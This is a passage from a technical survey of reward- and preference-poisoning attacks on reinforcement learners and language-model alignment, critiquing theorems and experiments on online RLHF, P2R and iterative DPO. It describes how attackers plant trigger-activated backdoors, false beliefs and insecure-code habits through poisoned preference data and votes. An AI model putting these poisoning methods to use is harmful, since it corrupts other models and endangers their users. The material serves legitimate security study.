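$$h_0 = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20, \qquad h_k = 20 + 19\,h_{k-1}.$$

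Reaching a state three places to the left takes about 8,000 steps on average, and four places about 153,000. Each extra state multiplies the wait by roughly 19. (The closed formula in the appendix gives much smaller numbers and is wrong even for a single place, where it yields about 1.2 steps instead of 20, but it grows at the same exponential rate.)

This calculation is not a lower bound for fixed attacks in general, because the learner does not follow the target policy at first. Its estimates all start at zero and every move has a negative reward, so it initially tends to choose actions it has not tried. It may reach the left end long before it settles on moving right, and an attacker could choose fixed rewards that encourage this. If the chain experiments ran for 100,000 rounds, as the paper's other runs on the chain did, the measured attack cost grew by a factor of at most about 3.6 per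 added state on average.

The evidence for exponential growth is therefore experimental and depends on how well the search worked. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best fixed attack with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. When they used TD3 to find an adaptive attack without a hand-designed starting point, it did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests. It did much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack, and in one test on a 10-by-10 grid it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500. A stronger search might also have found faster fixed attacks.

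The adaptive attack is also proven to be fast only when it targets few states. If the attacker targets $k$ states and the learner has $|A|$ actions, the bound includes a factor of $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of random choices. With two actions and 10% random choices, that factor is 20 for one target state and 3.2 million for five. The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. On the chain, the target policy covers the middle states and the leftmost one, so $k$ grows with the chain's length. The roughly linear growth in the experiment is therefore better than the theorem guarantees.

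### What counts as cost

Zhang and colleagues define cost as the number of rounds in which the learner's table disagrees with the target policy, which differs from attack cost as the term is used for labels. The Fast Adaptive Attack might alter few rewards, since it changes a reward only when the update would otherwise put the wrong action first. The fixed attacker keeps reporting altered rewards even after the learner has adopted the target. However, the paper compares rounds, not altered rewards, so its figures don't measure any saving in falsified answers.

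The definition of success is also strict, because the learner counts as off target until its table is correct in every state the attacker cares about, including states it almost never visits. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser measure, the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions over all training steps. A learner on the chain that always tried to move right and never reached the left end would score almost perfectly.

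Under the looser measure, an attacker may need to see only the learner's current action. Xu and Singh's attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the environment's rules and keeps no record of earlier steps. It subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the learner takes a non-target action. When actions are continuous, the penalty is instead proportional to the distance from the target. Xu and Singh call this an "adaptive target attack", but it would be non-adaptive under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

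The theorem relies on the learner being good at its job. Suppose that in the altered environment, the learner's average distance from the best actions is at most $\delta$, except with probability $p$. The attack then leaves it within $\delta + p$ of the target actions on average, and the total change to rewards over $T$ steps is at most

$$(\delta + p)\,T\,\Delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, $p = 0.01$, a million steps and a maximum penalty of 0.5, the total penalty is at most 15,000. As in the bandit attacks, the attacker applies a penalty only when the learner strays. Xu and Singh assume that the learner masters the altered environment within $T$ steps, but this can take exponentially long on the chain if success requires reaching the leftmost state. They report that the attack worked against several modern algorithms on simulated control tasks such as MountainCar and HalfCheetah.

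So the value of observing the learner depends on the attacker's target. An attacker who wants to change what the learner usually does can rely on it to visit the relevant states, but one who wants to change its behaviour in a rare situation has to wait for that situation or create it. Creating it requires some knowledge of what the learner will do next. In preference learning for language models, prompts often come from a separate source. Changing the model's behaviour would then not make a particular prompt appear more often, so an attacker could not steer the system to it as the Fast Adaptive Attack steers a Q-learner. Steering might still be possible within a long conversation, where the model's earlier replies influence later ones.

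### Poisoning a learner that adapts from its context

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) directly compares adaptive and fixed attackers that corrupt equal shares of the feedback. The main learner is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a small neural network trained on many decision problems to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. On a new problem, its weights stay fixed and it learns by reading the growing record, so corrupted rewards in the record can mislead it.

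The test problem is an ordinary bandit with five arms and 500 rounds. Each arm's average reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The attacker can alter the reward in a random 10%, 20% or 40% of rounds and tries to maximise the learner's regret, with no particular target. The fixed attacker adds a set amount to each arm's reward in those rounds. The adaptive attacker is a neural network that also takes the history of the learner's choices and the true rewards as input, but not the learner's internal state. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained both attackers for 400 training rounds and repeated the experiment ten times.

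The table gives the average regret from attackers trained against Thompson sampling. For comparison, choosing arms at random would produce a regret of about 167.

| Learner | No attack | Fixed, 10% of rounds | Adaptive, 10% | Fixed, 40% | Adaptive, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 104.2 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 29.2 | 94.0 | 87.8 | 103.9 |
| Robust UCB, which discards extreme rewards | 9.2 to 15.8 | 19.6 | 53.3 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
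| DPT | 12.1 | 21.9 | 47.1 | 61.6 | 82.1 |
| DPT trained against fixed attackers | 11.8 to 13.8 | 14.2 | 39.7 | 29.8 | 81.0 |
| DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 16.7 to 21.3 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 42.6 | 36.4 |

Against Thompson sampling, the adaptive attacker did about as much damage with access to the rewards in 10% of rounds as the fixed attacker did with 40%. The result for UCB was similar, and against robust UCB the adaptive attacker needed between a quarter and half as many rounds as the fixed one. When both attackers had access to 40% of rounds, the adaptive attacker's advantage against Thompson sampling was too small to distinguish from chance, and it had no advantage against robust UCB.

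The saving is less certain than the averages suggest. The 95% interval for the adaptive attacker at 10% runs from about 62 to 120, compared with 26 to 29 for the fixed attacker. The adaptive attacker's results also barely changed as its share of rounds rose, at 91.0, 91.6 and 104.2, which suggests that something other than access limited it. The attackers' training penalized large changes but did not cap their size, so the two attackers could have access to equal shares of rounds but make changes of different sizes.

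Defences trained against fixed attackers worked less well against adaptive ones. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained some copies of DPT alongside an attacker, so that the network learned to discount corrupted rewards. Copies trained against fixed attackers had a regret of 14.2 when a fixed attacker altered 10% of rounds, close to their regret without an attack, but 39.7 against an adaptive attacker. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the 39.7 to 22.6 but gave worse results when there was no attack.

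An attacker who corrupts comparisons would find it harder to exploit access to a random 10% of rounds. With numerical rewards, an attacker can make up for rare access with larger changes. In this experiment, the size limit would let an attacker lower one arm's reward by 3, and doing so in 10% of rounds would lower that arm's average by 0.3. But an attacker who can falsify only a random 10% of comparison labels cannot, in the long run, reverse a true win rate above about 56%. An adaptive attacker could still try to exploit bad luck early in a run, when a few labels might lead the learner to stop asking about the better option.

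### The most a reacting attacker can do

Testing particular attacks cannot rule out a more harmful one. Bose and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the total harm that any adaptive attacker could cause. They note that earlier work, including Wang and Chaudhuri's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), found that adaptive attackers can be stronger than fixed ones, but their own theorems do not measure the difference.

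They treat the learner as a rule that turns its current parameters $\theta$ and one new data point into new parameters $\theta'$. Each data point is poisoned with a fixed probability, and the attacker picks the poisoned value $z$ after seeing the whole history. This makes the attack a Markov decision process, the kind of sequential decision problem that reinforcement learning solves. The states are the learner's parameters, the actions are the poisoned values, and the attacker's reward is the harm $\ell(\theta)$ that the current parameters cause. Because the next parameters depend only on the current ones and the new data point, an attacker maximizing long-run average harm can do as well using only the current parameters as using the whole history.

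For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the average harm is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z\big] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

To see why, suppose the attack has continued long enough for the distribution of parameters to settle. The average of $\lambda(\theta')$ then equals the average of $\lambda(\theta)$, so the two $\lambda$ terms cancel on average. The average harm therefore equals the average of the whole expression, which can't exceed its maximum. Any choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, and a good choice gives a tight one.

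A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. The learner estimates the average of a stream of numbers by moving a tenth of the way towards each new one, so $\theta' = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,z$. Honest numbers have mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker replaces 5% of them with values between −3 and 3 and wants to maximise the average of $\theta^2$, the squared error. Taking $\lambda(\theta) = 6.6\,\theta^2$, the expression is largest when the attacker picks 3 or −3, whichever has the same sign as $\theta$, and it then equals

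$$-0.254\,\theta^2 + 0.178\,|\theta| + 0.092.$$

Its maximum is about 0.124, so no attacker with 5% of the data can push the average squared error above that.

In the same model, the error without an attacker is 0.053, because the estimate keeps moving with each honest number. An attacker who always sends 3 raises it to 0.095, and one who sends 3 when the estimate is positive and −3 when it is negative raises it to roughly 0.11. To cause an error of 0.124, the attacker who always sends 3 would need 7% of the data. Watching the learner therefore reduces the number of poisoned points needed by at most two in every seven. This advantage disappears as the learning rate approaches zero, because the reacting attacker gains only by amplifying the learner's random movements, which are small when it learns slowly.

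The gain is small because this learner takes whatever data arrives. Bandit learners choose which comparisons to request, so an attacker can save more of its corruption budget by waiting for the ones that matter, as in Di and colleagues' lower bound.

### Certificates for classifiers and reward models

Bose and colleagues use their limit, which they call a certificate, to choose the learner's settings. In the mean-estimation case, the defence adds random noise to each update. The general theorem printed for this case has a sign error that makes its conditions impossible to satisfy. With the sign corrected, noise can only raise the certificate; in one dimension, noise of variance $S$ adds $0.066\,S$ to the limit above. This is hard to reconcile with their report that noise with a tuned shape clearly reduced the error in a 20-dimensional simulation.

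The second case is a linear classifier, which labels an input $x$ as 1 or −1 according to the sign of $\theta^\top x$. The defence is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that stops a long run of poisoned points from pushing them arbitrarily far. Bose and colleagues tested it on small image tasks, such as telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with between 1% and 5% of the data poisoned. They tuned the learner on other pairs of digits and then tried three attacks. Two used the current weights to find a harmful input, in one large step or several small ones, and the third flipped the label of an arbitrary point. All measured losses stayed below the certificate. Because they plotted only the most harmful attack at each level of poisoning, the results don't show how much the weight-based attacks gained over label flips.

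They also trained a reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored individual language-model responses for qualities such as helpfulness, rather than comparing responses. A fixed language model, BERT, converted each prompt and response into features, and a linear model learned to predict the score from a stream of examples. Poor choices of learning rate and regularisation left the model vulnerable to adaptive attackers, while well-chosen ones gave lower certificates.

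The classifier theorem could apply unchanged to some preference comparisons. If $x$ is the difference between two responses' features and the label $y$ records which one won, a linear reward model trained on comparisons with the same loss is this classifier. Flipping a preference turns $yx$ into $-yx$, and the theorem already lets the attacker choose any vector of length up to 1. But the theorem assumes that honest data come from a fixed distribution, and in online RLHF the data change as the model does. The general certificate still holds there, since its proof assumes only a rule for how one set of parameters leads to the next. Bose and colleagues leave computing it for a neural network to future work.

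| Study | Learner and feedback | What the attacker sees | Cost saved by reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Q-learning, numerical rewards | States and actions; the adaptive attacker also sees the Q-table | 30 rounds off target instead of 9,430 on a five-state chain, with larger changes allowed; no count of altered rewards |
| Xu and Singh | Deep reinforcement learning, numerical rewards | States, actions and rewards, but not the learner | No comparison with an attacker who reads the learner |
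| Sasnauskas and colleagues | Five-armed bandit, numerical rewards | The chosen arm and its true reward; the adaptive attacker also sees the history | About fourfold against Thompson sampling when the attacker reaches 10% of rounds; little or none at 40% |
| Bose and colleagues | Mean estimation, numerical data | The learner's parameters and history | At most two poisoned points in seven in the worked example |

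## The attack theorem for online RLHF

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, published by Yang and colleagues in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2025, is the most direct attempt to extend the bandit attacks to online RLHF. The attacker falsifies comparisons while a reinforcement learner is still collecting them. UC Davis hosts a draft with the full proofs. Yang and Lai, two of the paper's four authors, cited no other study of attacks on online RLHF or defences against them when they reviewed the literature in their October 2026 work on robust DPO with Xu.

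### Turning comparisons into rewards

The attacked learner uses the preference-to-reward interface (P2R), which lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) designed P2R in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to ask people as few questions as possible.

P2R first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, as a fixed reference. It also keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, P2R does the following.

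1. If it has already given $\tau$ a reward, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it checks how far the functions in the set disagree about $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$. If they differ by less than $2\epsilon_0$, it returns the value from any one of them and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree by more, it has labellers compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. It takes the share of wins $\bar o$ and finds the reward difference that would produce it, $\hat r = \sigma^{-1}(\bar o)$.
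4. It removes from the set every function that fits the stored estimates too poorly.

If $\tau$ beats the reference in 62% of comparisons, for example, its estimated reward is $\ln(0.62/0.38) \approx 0.49$ above the reference's. P2R needs to know the preference curve $\sigma$ for this conversion. Wang and colleagues prove that without the curve, even knowing every win rate exactly may not be enough to identify the best policy.

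The number of questions depends on how much one answer reveals about other trajectories. Wang and colleagues measure this with the *eluder dimension* $d$, roughly the longest list of trajectories on which each new reward could still come as a surprise to a learner who knew the earlier ones. For a table with a separate reward in each entry, $d$ is about the number of entries. P2R asks about at most $d$ trajectories, so it collects at most $dm$ labels. With $m$ large enough for the guarantee, the total is of order

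$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $\alpha$ is the minimum slope of the preference curve, which the dueling-bandit papers write as $\kappa$, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate while still finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. The threshold $\epsilon_0$ is half of $g(\epsilon)$.

### Making everything else look worthless

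Yang and colleagues' attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ that takes one fixed action in each state. Let $T^\dagger$ be the set of trajectories this policy could produce, which may contain more than one because the environment can respond to the same action in different ways. The attacker applies a rule each time a labeller compares a trajectory $\tau$ with the reference.

- If $\tau$ is in $T^\dagger$, the attacker passes on the true answer.
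- If it is not, the attacker replaces the answer with a biased coin toss, which $\tau$ wins with probability $\sigma(-r^*(\tau_0))$. Here $r^*$ is the true reward, and this is how often a trajectory worth zero, the lowest possible reward, would beat the reference.

The recorded answers then look like honest answers under a different reward function $r^\dagger$, which equals the true reward on $T^\dagger$ and zero elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues' proof for RUCB uses the same substitution.

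The target policy is optimal under $r^\dagger$. Only trajectories in $T^\dagger$ earn reward, and they occur only if the policy takes the target action at every step. Because the target policy always does this, no other policy can make any of these trajectories more likely. By P2R's guarantee applied to $r^\dagger$, the learner ends up with a policy whose value under $r^\dagger$ is within $\epsilon$ of the target policy's.

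The attacker needs to recognise target trajectories and know the true reward of the reference, but it doesn't need to know the learner's set of reward functions. In bandit terms, this is a post-action attacker. The proof also assumes that the learner's class of reward functions contains $r^\dagger$. A tabular class always does, but a linear class may not, because it may be unable to give one behaviour its true reward and every other behaviour zero.

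### The cost bound counts every label

Yang and colleagues prove that the attack falsifies at most order $d^2/(\epsilon^2\alpha^2)$ labels, ignoring logarithms. The proof observes that P2R asks about at most $d$ trajectories, $m$ times each, and that the attacker can falsify no more answers than that. The bound is therefore the number of labels P2R collects in the whole run, and it would hold just as well for an attacker who falsified all of them. (For learners that use tables, $g(\epsilon)$ is $\epsilon/4H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, so the bound should also contain a factor of $H^2$.)

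The simulation allows an estimate of the share of labels the attack needs. An agent starts each episode in the centre of an 11×11 grid and makes five moves. It can go up, right, down or left, or stay put, and the average reward depends only on the move. An intended move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent makes a random move. The labellers compare single moves instead of whole episodes, so a "trajectory" is one of 605 pairs of a cell and a move. Without corruption, the best policy is always to move right. The target policy is always to move down, and the reference is a move down from the centre.

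| Move | True reward | Honest win rate against the reference | Win rate under attack | Labels the attacker must reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 64.6% | 45.0% | 19.5% |
| Up | 0.7 | 62.2% | 45.0% | 17.2% |
| Stay | 0.5 | 57.4% | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Left | 0.3 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Down (target) | 0.2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | None |

If P2R queries all five moves equally often, the attacker has to reverse about 11% of all labels. The rule as written tosses a coin regardless of the true answer, which falsifies about 41%. More data does not reduce these shares, because P2R fixes the number of comparisons per trajectory in advance. In dueling bandits, the share falls in longer runs because the number of falsified labels grows only logarithmically.

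The attack worked in simulation. Over five runs, the agent learned to move right without the attack and down with it. Yang and colleagues also report that the number of attacked trajectories grew more slowly than the total number. This follows from P2R's design, because it queries each combination of cell and move at most once. An agent that makes five moves from the centre can act in only 41 of the 121 cells, so P2R queries at most 205 combinations however long the run lasts.

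The same feature allows an attack that needs less corruption. Raising the target's rewards takes a lot of corruption in an ordinary bandit, but P2R stores its estimate for a move and never queries that move again. An attacker could leave the other moves alone and make "down" beat the reference slightly more than 64.6% of the time. In every cell except the centre, this means corrupting about 15% of the labels for one of the five moves, or 3% of all labels. In the centre, the reference is itself the move down, so the attacker would have to lower the other moves' rewards. Yang and colleagues do not analyse such an attack or prove a lower bound on the corruption needed.

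### From a near-optimal value to the target policy

A policy can score nearly as well as the target and still behave differently. Yang and colleagues claim instead that the two policies must behave alike, with a total variation distance between them of at most $\epsilon/H$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of trajectories.

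Their proof correctly derives

$$\sum_{\tau\in T^\dagger} P(\tau\mid\pi^\dagger)\, r^*(\tau)\,\big(1-\hat\pi(\tau)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the learned policy takes the target action at every step of $\tau$. It then replaces $r^*(\tau)$ with the maximum possible reward, $H$, on the grounds that the inequality holds for every reward function. But a different reward function would have produced a different learned policy, so the proof cannot change the rewards and keep the policy. What follows is a distance of at most $\epsilon/r_{\min}$, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest true reward of any target trajectory.

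The difference matters at the simulation's settings, $H=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. Suppose every target trajectory is worth 1, the reward for five moves down. A policy that follows the target in only 90% of episodes loses 0.1 under $r^\dagger$, so it is near-optimal. Its distance from the target is 0.1, five times the claimed limit of 0.02. The guarantee is weaker still when labellers judge single moves. Each move other than down then lowers the reward by 0.2, so a near-optimal policy could make one such move in half of its episodes.

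If the target trajectories have a total reward of at most $\epsilon$, every policy is near-optimal under $r^\dagger$, and the theorem gives no guarantee about what the agent learns. The attack is therefore least reliable for the most harmful targets, because it never raises the target above its true reward. Making every target trajectory appear to have a total reward of $H$ would also repair the proof, because the claimed limit of $\epsilon/H$ would then be correct.

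For offline training, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* justifies the corresponding step. It analyses DPO with log-linear policies and a penalty on large changes to the weights. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that its upward curvature is at least some $c > 0$ in every direction. If the gradient of the loss after the flips has length at most $\epsilon$ at the target weights, the trained weights lie within $\epsilon/c$ of them, and similar weights give similar policies.

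The same paper proves that the attacker must flip at least $(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \epsilon)/(2\beta)$ labels, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest loss at the target weights. The online result has no such lower bound. The gradient is a sum over the dataset, so for a given target the minimum grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. If each comparison adds 0.02 to the gradient's norm on average and $\beta=0.1$, the attacker must flip at least 10% of the labels.

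### R-P2R and its constants

Yang and colleagues also propose a defence, Robust P2R (R-P2R). The learner must know a limit $C$ on the number of false labels per trajectory. After the $m$ comparisons, it raises the share of wins from $\bar o$ to

$$\bar o + \gamma(1-\bar o), \qquad \gamma = \frac{C}{C+m},$$

and converts the result to a reward as before. The idea is that a low score might be the attacker's doing, so a more generous estimate will keep the algorithm exploring. The theorem guarantees a policy within $\epsilon$ of the true best, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, if

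$$m = \max\left\{\frac{256\,d\ln(4d/\delta)}{\epsilon_0^2\alpha^2},\ \frac{32\,C\sqrt d}{\alpha\epsilon_0}\right\}.$$

The simulation uses $d=605$, $\delta=0.01$, $\epsilon_0=0.0025$ and $\alpha=0.196$. The first term is then about $8.0\times10^{12}$ comparisons of a single cell and move with the reference. A computer can simulate that many answers by drawing their total as one random number, but a person giving one answer per second would need about 250,000 years.

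The attacker's budget was $C = 8\sqrt d\,\ln(4d/\delta)/(\epsilon_0\alpha)$, about 5.0 million flips per trajectory, or one label in 1.6 million. With these settings, R-P2R's guarantee never covers a larger share of false labels, because under a larger budget the second term in the formula would dominate and $m$ would grow in proportion to $C$.

The R-P2R learner under attack and ordinary P2R without an attack both took the optimal action 97.72% of the time, differing by 104 actions in 25 million. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that the defence works, but they did not run ordinary P2R against the same attacker. It would almost certainly have done as well, because flipping one label in 1.6 million lowers the estimated reward of moving right by about 0.000003, far less than its 0.1 lead over the next-best move.

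The adjustment itself does little. Yang and colleagues note that it leaves the order of the trajectories' scores unchanged, so it also cannot restore an order that false labels have reversed. In their proof, the protection comes from a large $m$. Without the adjustment, the error that the proof attributes to false labels would halve, from $4C/(\alpha m)$ to $2C/(\alpha m)$.

The guarantee is also far from the point at which the learner would fail. With 8 trillion comparisons per trajectory, ordinary P2R would keep ranking "right" above "up" until the attacker could reverse about 1.2% of the labels for each trajectory, roughly 19,000 times the budget in the simulation. A test with budgets near that level would have shown whether R-P2R improves on ordinary P2R.

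Even these numbers assume the favourable case in which labellers compare single moves, whose rewards differ by at most 1, giving a minimum slope of 0.196. If labellers compared whole five-move episodes, rewards could differ by up to 5, the minimum slope would be about 0.0066, and $m$ would rise about 870-fold. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a measure of the slope near the comparisons actually made could replace the minimum.

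### The reference trajectory

The attack works only if the reference belongs to $T^\dagger$ or has a true reward of exactly zero. Otherwise the rule would contradict the preference model, because the reference would no longer have a 50% probability of being preferred when compared with itself. In the grid, Yang and colleagues met this condition by choosing a target move as the reference. But P2R is supposed to draw the reference from a random policy, which would pick the target action five times in a row in only one in 3,125 episodes.

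Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so a reference reward of zero means that no trajectory is worse than the reference. This is somewhat plausible for a language model, because a random policy would emit random words and few responses are worse than that. But comparisons with a reference that loses to nearly everything barely distinguish between good responses. A response whose reward is 5 higher than the reference's wins 99.3% of the time, and one whose reward is 4 higher wins 98.2% of the time, so an attacker could change their order by reversing slightly more than 1 in 100 labels on the better response.

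### How close the setting is to a language model

As in real training, P2R learns rewards from comparisons made while the policy is changing, and the policy then trains on those estimates. It also rates many trajectories without asking a labeller, so a batch of false answers can alter the rewards of behaviour that no labeller judged. Errors in a neural reward model spread in roughly the same way.

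The target policy is harder to carry over to language models. In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word, so a policy with one fixed action per state gives one exact response to each prompt. Under $r^\dagger$, every other response earns zero, even one that differs from the target by a single word. The grid algorithm finds the target because it tries every move in every cell it can reach. A language model that learns from its own samples would hardly ever produce the exact response, so nearly all of its labels would be random and would not move it towards the target.

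Yang and colleagues need the target policy to choose a fixed action because their proof fails for a policy that mixes several. If the target policy chose between two responses at random, a policy that always gave the better one would score higher. An attacker on a language model would more plausibly want any response from a class, such as answers that recommend a certain product. The proof adapts to that case for a single prompt. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best under $r^\dagger$ gives a response outside the class with probability at most $\epsilon$ divided by the true reward of the best response inside it. Within the class, the learner would favour whichever response people actually like most.

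The other obstacle is that P2R needs $m$ independent answers to the same question, and Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that one person would rank identical copies of a pair independently. Language-model developers usually collect one answer per pair, and both responses come from models in use at the time. Some methods, such as iterative DPO, never estimate a reward. Developers also could not adopt P2R's schedule, because a linear reward model with 4,096 features and the grid's other settings would require more than $10^{17}$ labels.

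## Experiments on language models and what they imply for iterative DPO

Most published poisoning experiments on language models alter a fixed dataset before training starts. They use neural networks and real preference data, unlike the analysis of P2R, but their attackers cannot react to the model. Two studies come closer to a live system. In one, an attacker steers a model with prompts and votes, and in the other, an attacker poisons two consecutive training stages. No published experiment seems to falsify labels over several rounds of iterative DPO, so any estimate for such a loop has to combine these results with the theory of how a single flipped label affects training.

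### Budgets in fixed-dataset experiments

Only one of the main experiments limits the attacker to flipping labels. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues started from a 2023 method that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. They then computed a smaller set of flips that would have the same effect on a reward model with fixed features. Models trained with DPO still wrote longer answers with 8% to 30% fewer flips.

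The other attackers change prompts or responses as well as labels. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They added the phrase to some prompts and swapped the winning and losing responses. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used triggers in the same way on 22 models, and in one of their two attacks also rewrote the winning response to mention a chosen name. In *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), the attacker voted on answers to the attacker's own prompts.

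| Study | Model | Goal | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | 1.5% of preference pairs | Complied with 92.8% of triggered requests |
| Kusaka and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-2-7b | Write longer answers | 5% of labels, or 3.5% after optimisation | Answers 108% longer, or 87% longer |
| Hillel and colleagues, 2025 | Zephyr-7B | Claim that an invented animal exists | 10% of 2,000 feedback records | Chose the false claim 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5% |
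| Fu and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 22 models | Mention a chosen name after a trigger | 3% of pairs | Mentions rose by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Fu and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 22 models | Be less helpful after a trigger | 5% of pairs | Automated helpfulness score fell by 21 to 58 points |

An attack's success depends on the trigger as well as the poisoned share, so these shares are not thresholds. When Fu and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 3% and changed only the trigger, the attack's success on Llama-3-8b ranged from 5% to 97%. All the models are open, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Tests of defences use much larger shares. *TPO* (2026), for example, swaps the winner and loser in 10% to 40% of the pairs in a training set.

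Even when the dataset is fixed, an attacker can use knowledge of the model. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks models that handle both images and text. It samples responses from the model, builds poisoned pairs from them, estimates how far each pair would reduce the model's preference for the right response, and keeps the most damaging pairs. This attack examines the model only once, but an attacker active during training could repeat these steps after every update.

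### Steering a model with prompts and votes

Hillel and colleagues' attacker has the same access as any user who can write prompts and rate the answers. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either an ordinary answer or a false one. For the invented animal, a "wag", the false answer was that it lives in the African jungle and likes apples.
2. The model answers. In separate tests, GPT-5 produced the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%.
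3. The attacker votes for the false answer when it appears and against the ordinary one.
4. The developer trains the model on these votes together with everyone else's.

The coin flip makes the model give the false answer only some of the time. If it never did, the attacker could not reward that answer with votes, and if it always did, training could hardly make the answer more likely.

This is a post-action attacker who doesn't see the model's weights or other users' votes. The attacker's votes create new records, so they resemble Zeng and colleagues' fake data more than label flips. Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack by mixing 200 poisoned records with 1,800 ordinary ones and training once. The attacker never saw the updated model or voted on its answers.

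Most of the tests used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of on pairs. After training, the model chose the false claim about the wag in 51% of multiple-choice questions, and in 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?". The rate was 97% when the attacker could write directly into the training data. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

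The attack had less effect on answers to open-ended questions. When asked what a wag is, the model went back to its original answer in every test with up to 5,000 records, even when 40% of them were poisoned. It repeated the false claim only after training on 10,000 records, 5,000 of them poisoned, and then in just 16% of answers. The attack worked better when it promoted something the model already did. After training on 200 poisoned records, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions.

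The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers, measured against the model before any fine-tuning, and in 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is far below 51%, whether it is the final rate or the increase. The DPO result is more relevant here because iterative DPO uses the DPO loss.

The number of poisoned records mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without poisoning and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean records do little to counteract the attack because they concern other subjects. Training also makes a fixed number of passes through the data, so each poisoned record gets the same number of updates no matter how many clean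 records there are.

In the bandit setting, honest comparisons of the same pair accumulate and outweigh the false ones. For a language model, however, the number of flips an attacker needs depends on how many honest labels concern the targeted behaviour, and those labels may be a small part of the dataset.

### Splitting a budget between two training stages

Sanderson and colleagues tested attacks that poison both preference training and supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers. The supervised data included 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. In some of these, they added the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to the prompt and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. In the DPO stage, they added the same phrase to some prompts and swapped the winner and loser.

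| Supervised examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Triggered harmful requests that Qwen3 1.7B obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget works better than using it all on one stage. But the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of 4,500 refusal examples is about 23 records, so the split attack used fewer poisoned records than the attack on DPO alone if the preference dataset had more than 4,500 pairs. The gain from 92.8% to 100% is also small. The larger benefit of splitting was that the backdoor appeared earlier in DPO training.

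Neither attack adapted to the model, since the share of poisoned data was fixed in advance and the poisoned examples were chosen at random. The study is relevant to iterative training because it shows how clean training affects an earlier attack. Before DPO, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make the model obey more than 90% of triggered requests. After clean DPO, that rate was near zero for all the models tested.

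Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training only deactivates the backdoor, because poisoned preference data can bring it back. In their longest experiment, however, poisoning the reward model in the final stage did not revive a backdoor planted in the supervised stage if the DPO stage between them was clean. A backdoor planted in the DPO stage did survive into the final stage, where the reward model was also poisoned.

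The clean stage worked with human comparisons from a fixed dataset, which contained plenty of contrast between harmful and harmless answers. In iterative DPO, the model generates the pairs. If it behaves normally without the trigger, honest labellers may never see the behaviour they would need to reject.

### What ten flips do to a batch

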